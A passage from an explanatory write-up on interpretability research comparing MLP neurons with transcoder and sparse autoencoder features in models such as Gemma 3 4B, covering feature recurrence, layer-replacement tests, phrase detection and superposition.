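| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

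In the TopK transcoders, more than 90% of neuron features recurred in both the smallest and the largest dictionaries. Of the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest and 1% in the largest. The number of recurring features levelled off near 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted twice, once for each sign. This would explain the stable core in Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders. A pair of sparse autoencoders gave a similar result under a looser definition suited to autoencoders, with 83% of neuron features recurring compared with 1.2% of the rest.

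The JumpReLU row is a serious exception, because at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and don't explain it, yet they say in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer. Most of the public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU, so the claim may not hold for the tools researchers use.

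Short training may partly explain the TopK results. Non-neuron features in a TopK transcoder stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48, while neuron features had moved completely away from theirs. A feature that has barely moved will differ between seeds. These transcoders saw about half a billion tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, whose overlap increased with training. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that fired at all had moved a long way.

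Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same training loss sooner. Two very different sets of features can therefore fit the layer about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a given set is the one the model uses.

### Replacing the layer with its most active neurons

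A further way to compare units is to run the model with only a few of them active in each MLP layer. Two measures describe the result. The unexplained variance measures how far the simplified layer's output y′ is from the real output y, whose average is ȳ:

unexplained variance = Σ |y − y′|² / Σ |y − ȳ|²

The KL divergence measures how far the simplified model's next-token probabilities q are from the original probabilities p:

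KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The two can disagree. An error in a direction that later layers ignore raises the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence.

Without adjustment, neurons did badly on both KL divergence and unexplained variance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained variance was above 1, so always outputting the average would have been more accurate. They then trained a single matrix for each layer to correct the output. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, both in Gemma 3 4B and in other models. The neurons' unexplained variance remained much higher than the transcoders'.

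The researchers take this to mean that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. But the comparison favours neurons, because the correction was trained directly to lower the KL divergence, and the paper doesn't describe doing the same for the transcoders. Each matrix also has about 6.6 million trainable parameters in Gemma 3 4B. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of the information needed to predict the output, but not that they use it better than transcoder features do.

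### What learned features capture and neurons do not

Neurons do worst on narrow concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found no neuron dedicated to the phrase "social security", and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases of this kind. For each phrase, they picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, then checked whether the passage that most activated each one contained the phrase. The passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and close to 0% for neurons.

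Classifiers built on neurons nevertheless detected the phrases very well, with an average score of 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 113 broader tasks in the same paper, such as recognising sentiment or a language, the best single neuron usually detected the concept better than the best single learned feature did. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons were ahead on 79 tasks and behind on 15. The phrase results cast doubt on this comparison, because they show that a neuron can separate the examples in a test without being about the concept.

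How well a transcoder represents phrases depends heavily on its training. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the top-passage check for 2.6% of phrases, compared with 0.6% for neurons. The rate rose to 21.7% when the transcoder was trained so that smaller subsets of its features also had to work on their own.

The word "red" shows how a learned feature can be clearer than any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" and asked for a translation. Three neurons in layer 22 responded. One also fires on "transparent", one fires on colours in general, and one fires on words that sound alike, such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had a feature whose strongest activations were all on "red". Its decoder direction was roughly

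0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (rid, rig, rip) + 0.09 × (the letter R)

where each term is the output direction of one neuron. This combination matched the feature with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the "red or transparent" neuron alone. A combination like this is what superposition predicts. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as preliminary evidence from one prompt.

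Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only moderately active. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage had activated. Neurons and transcoder features scored about the same when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but neurons scored noticeably lower when the passages came from the whole range of activations. This fits the low scores Paulo and colleagues found with passages from the whole range.

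Neurons also do worse in early layers. In the circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced, neuron features never made up more than a third of the early part, but they made up at least 40% of the late part for nearly every transcoder. Early neurons may respond to more unrelated things than late ones, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

Learned features may be less necessary in models with more neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Neurons in one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, passed the phrase check 20.1% of the time, far more often than neurons in the ordinary models. One layer of a similar Qwen model has 131,584 neurons, half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on that layer matched only 25.6% of its neurons,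 and they advise against using transcoders on such models for now.
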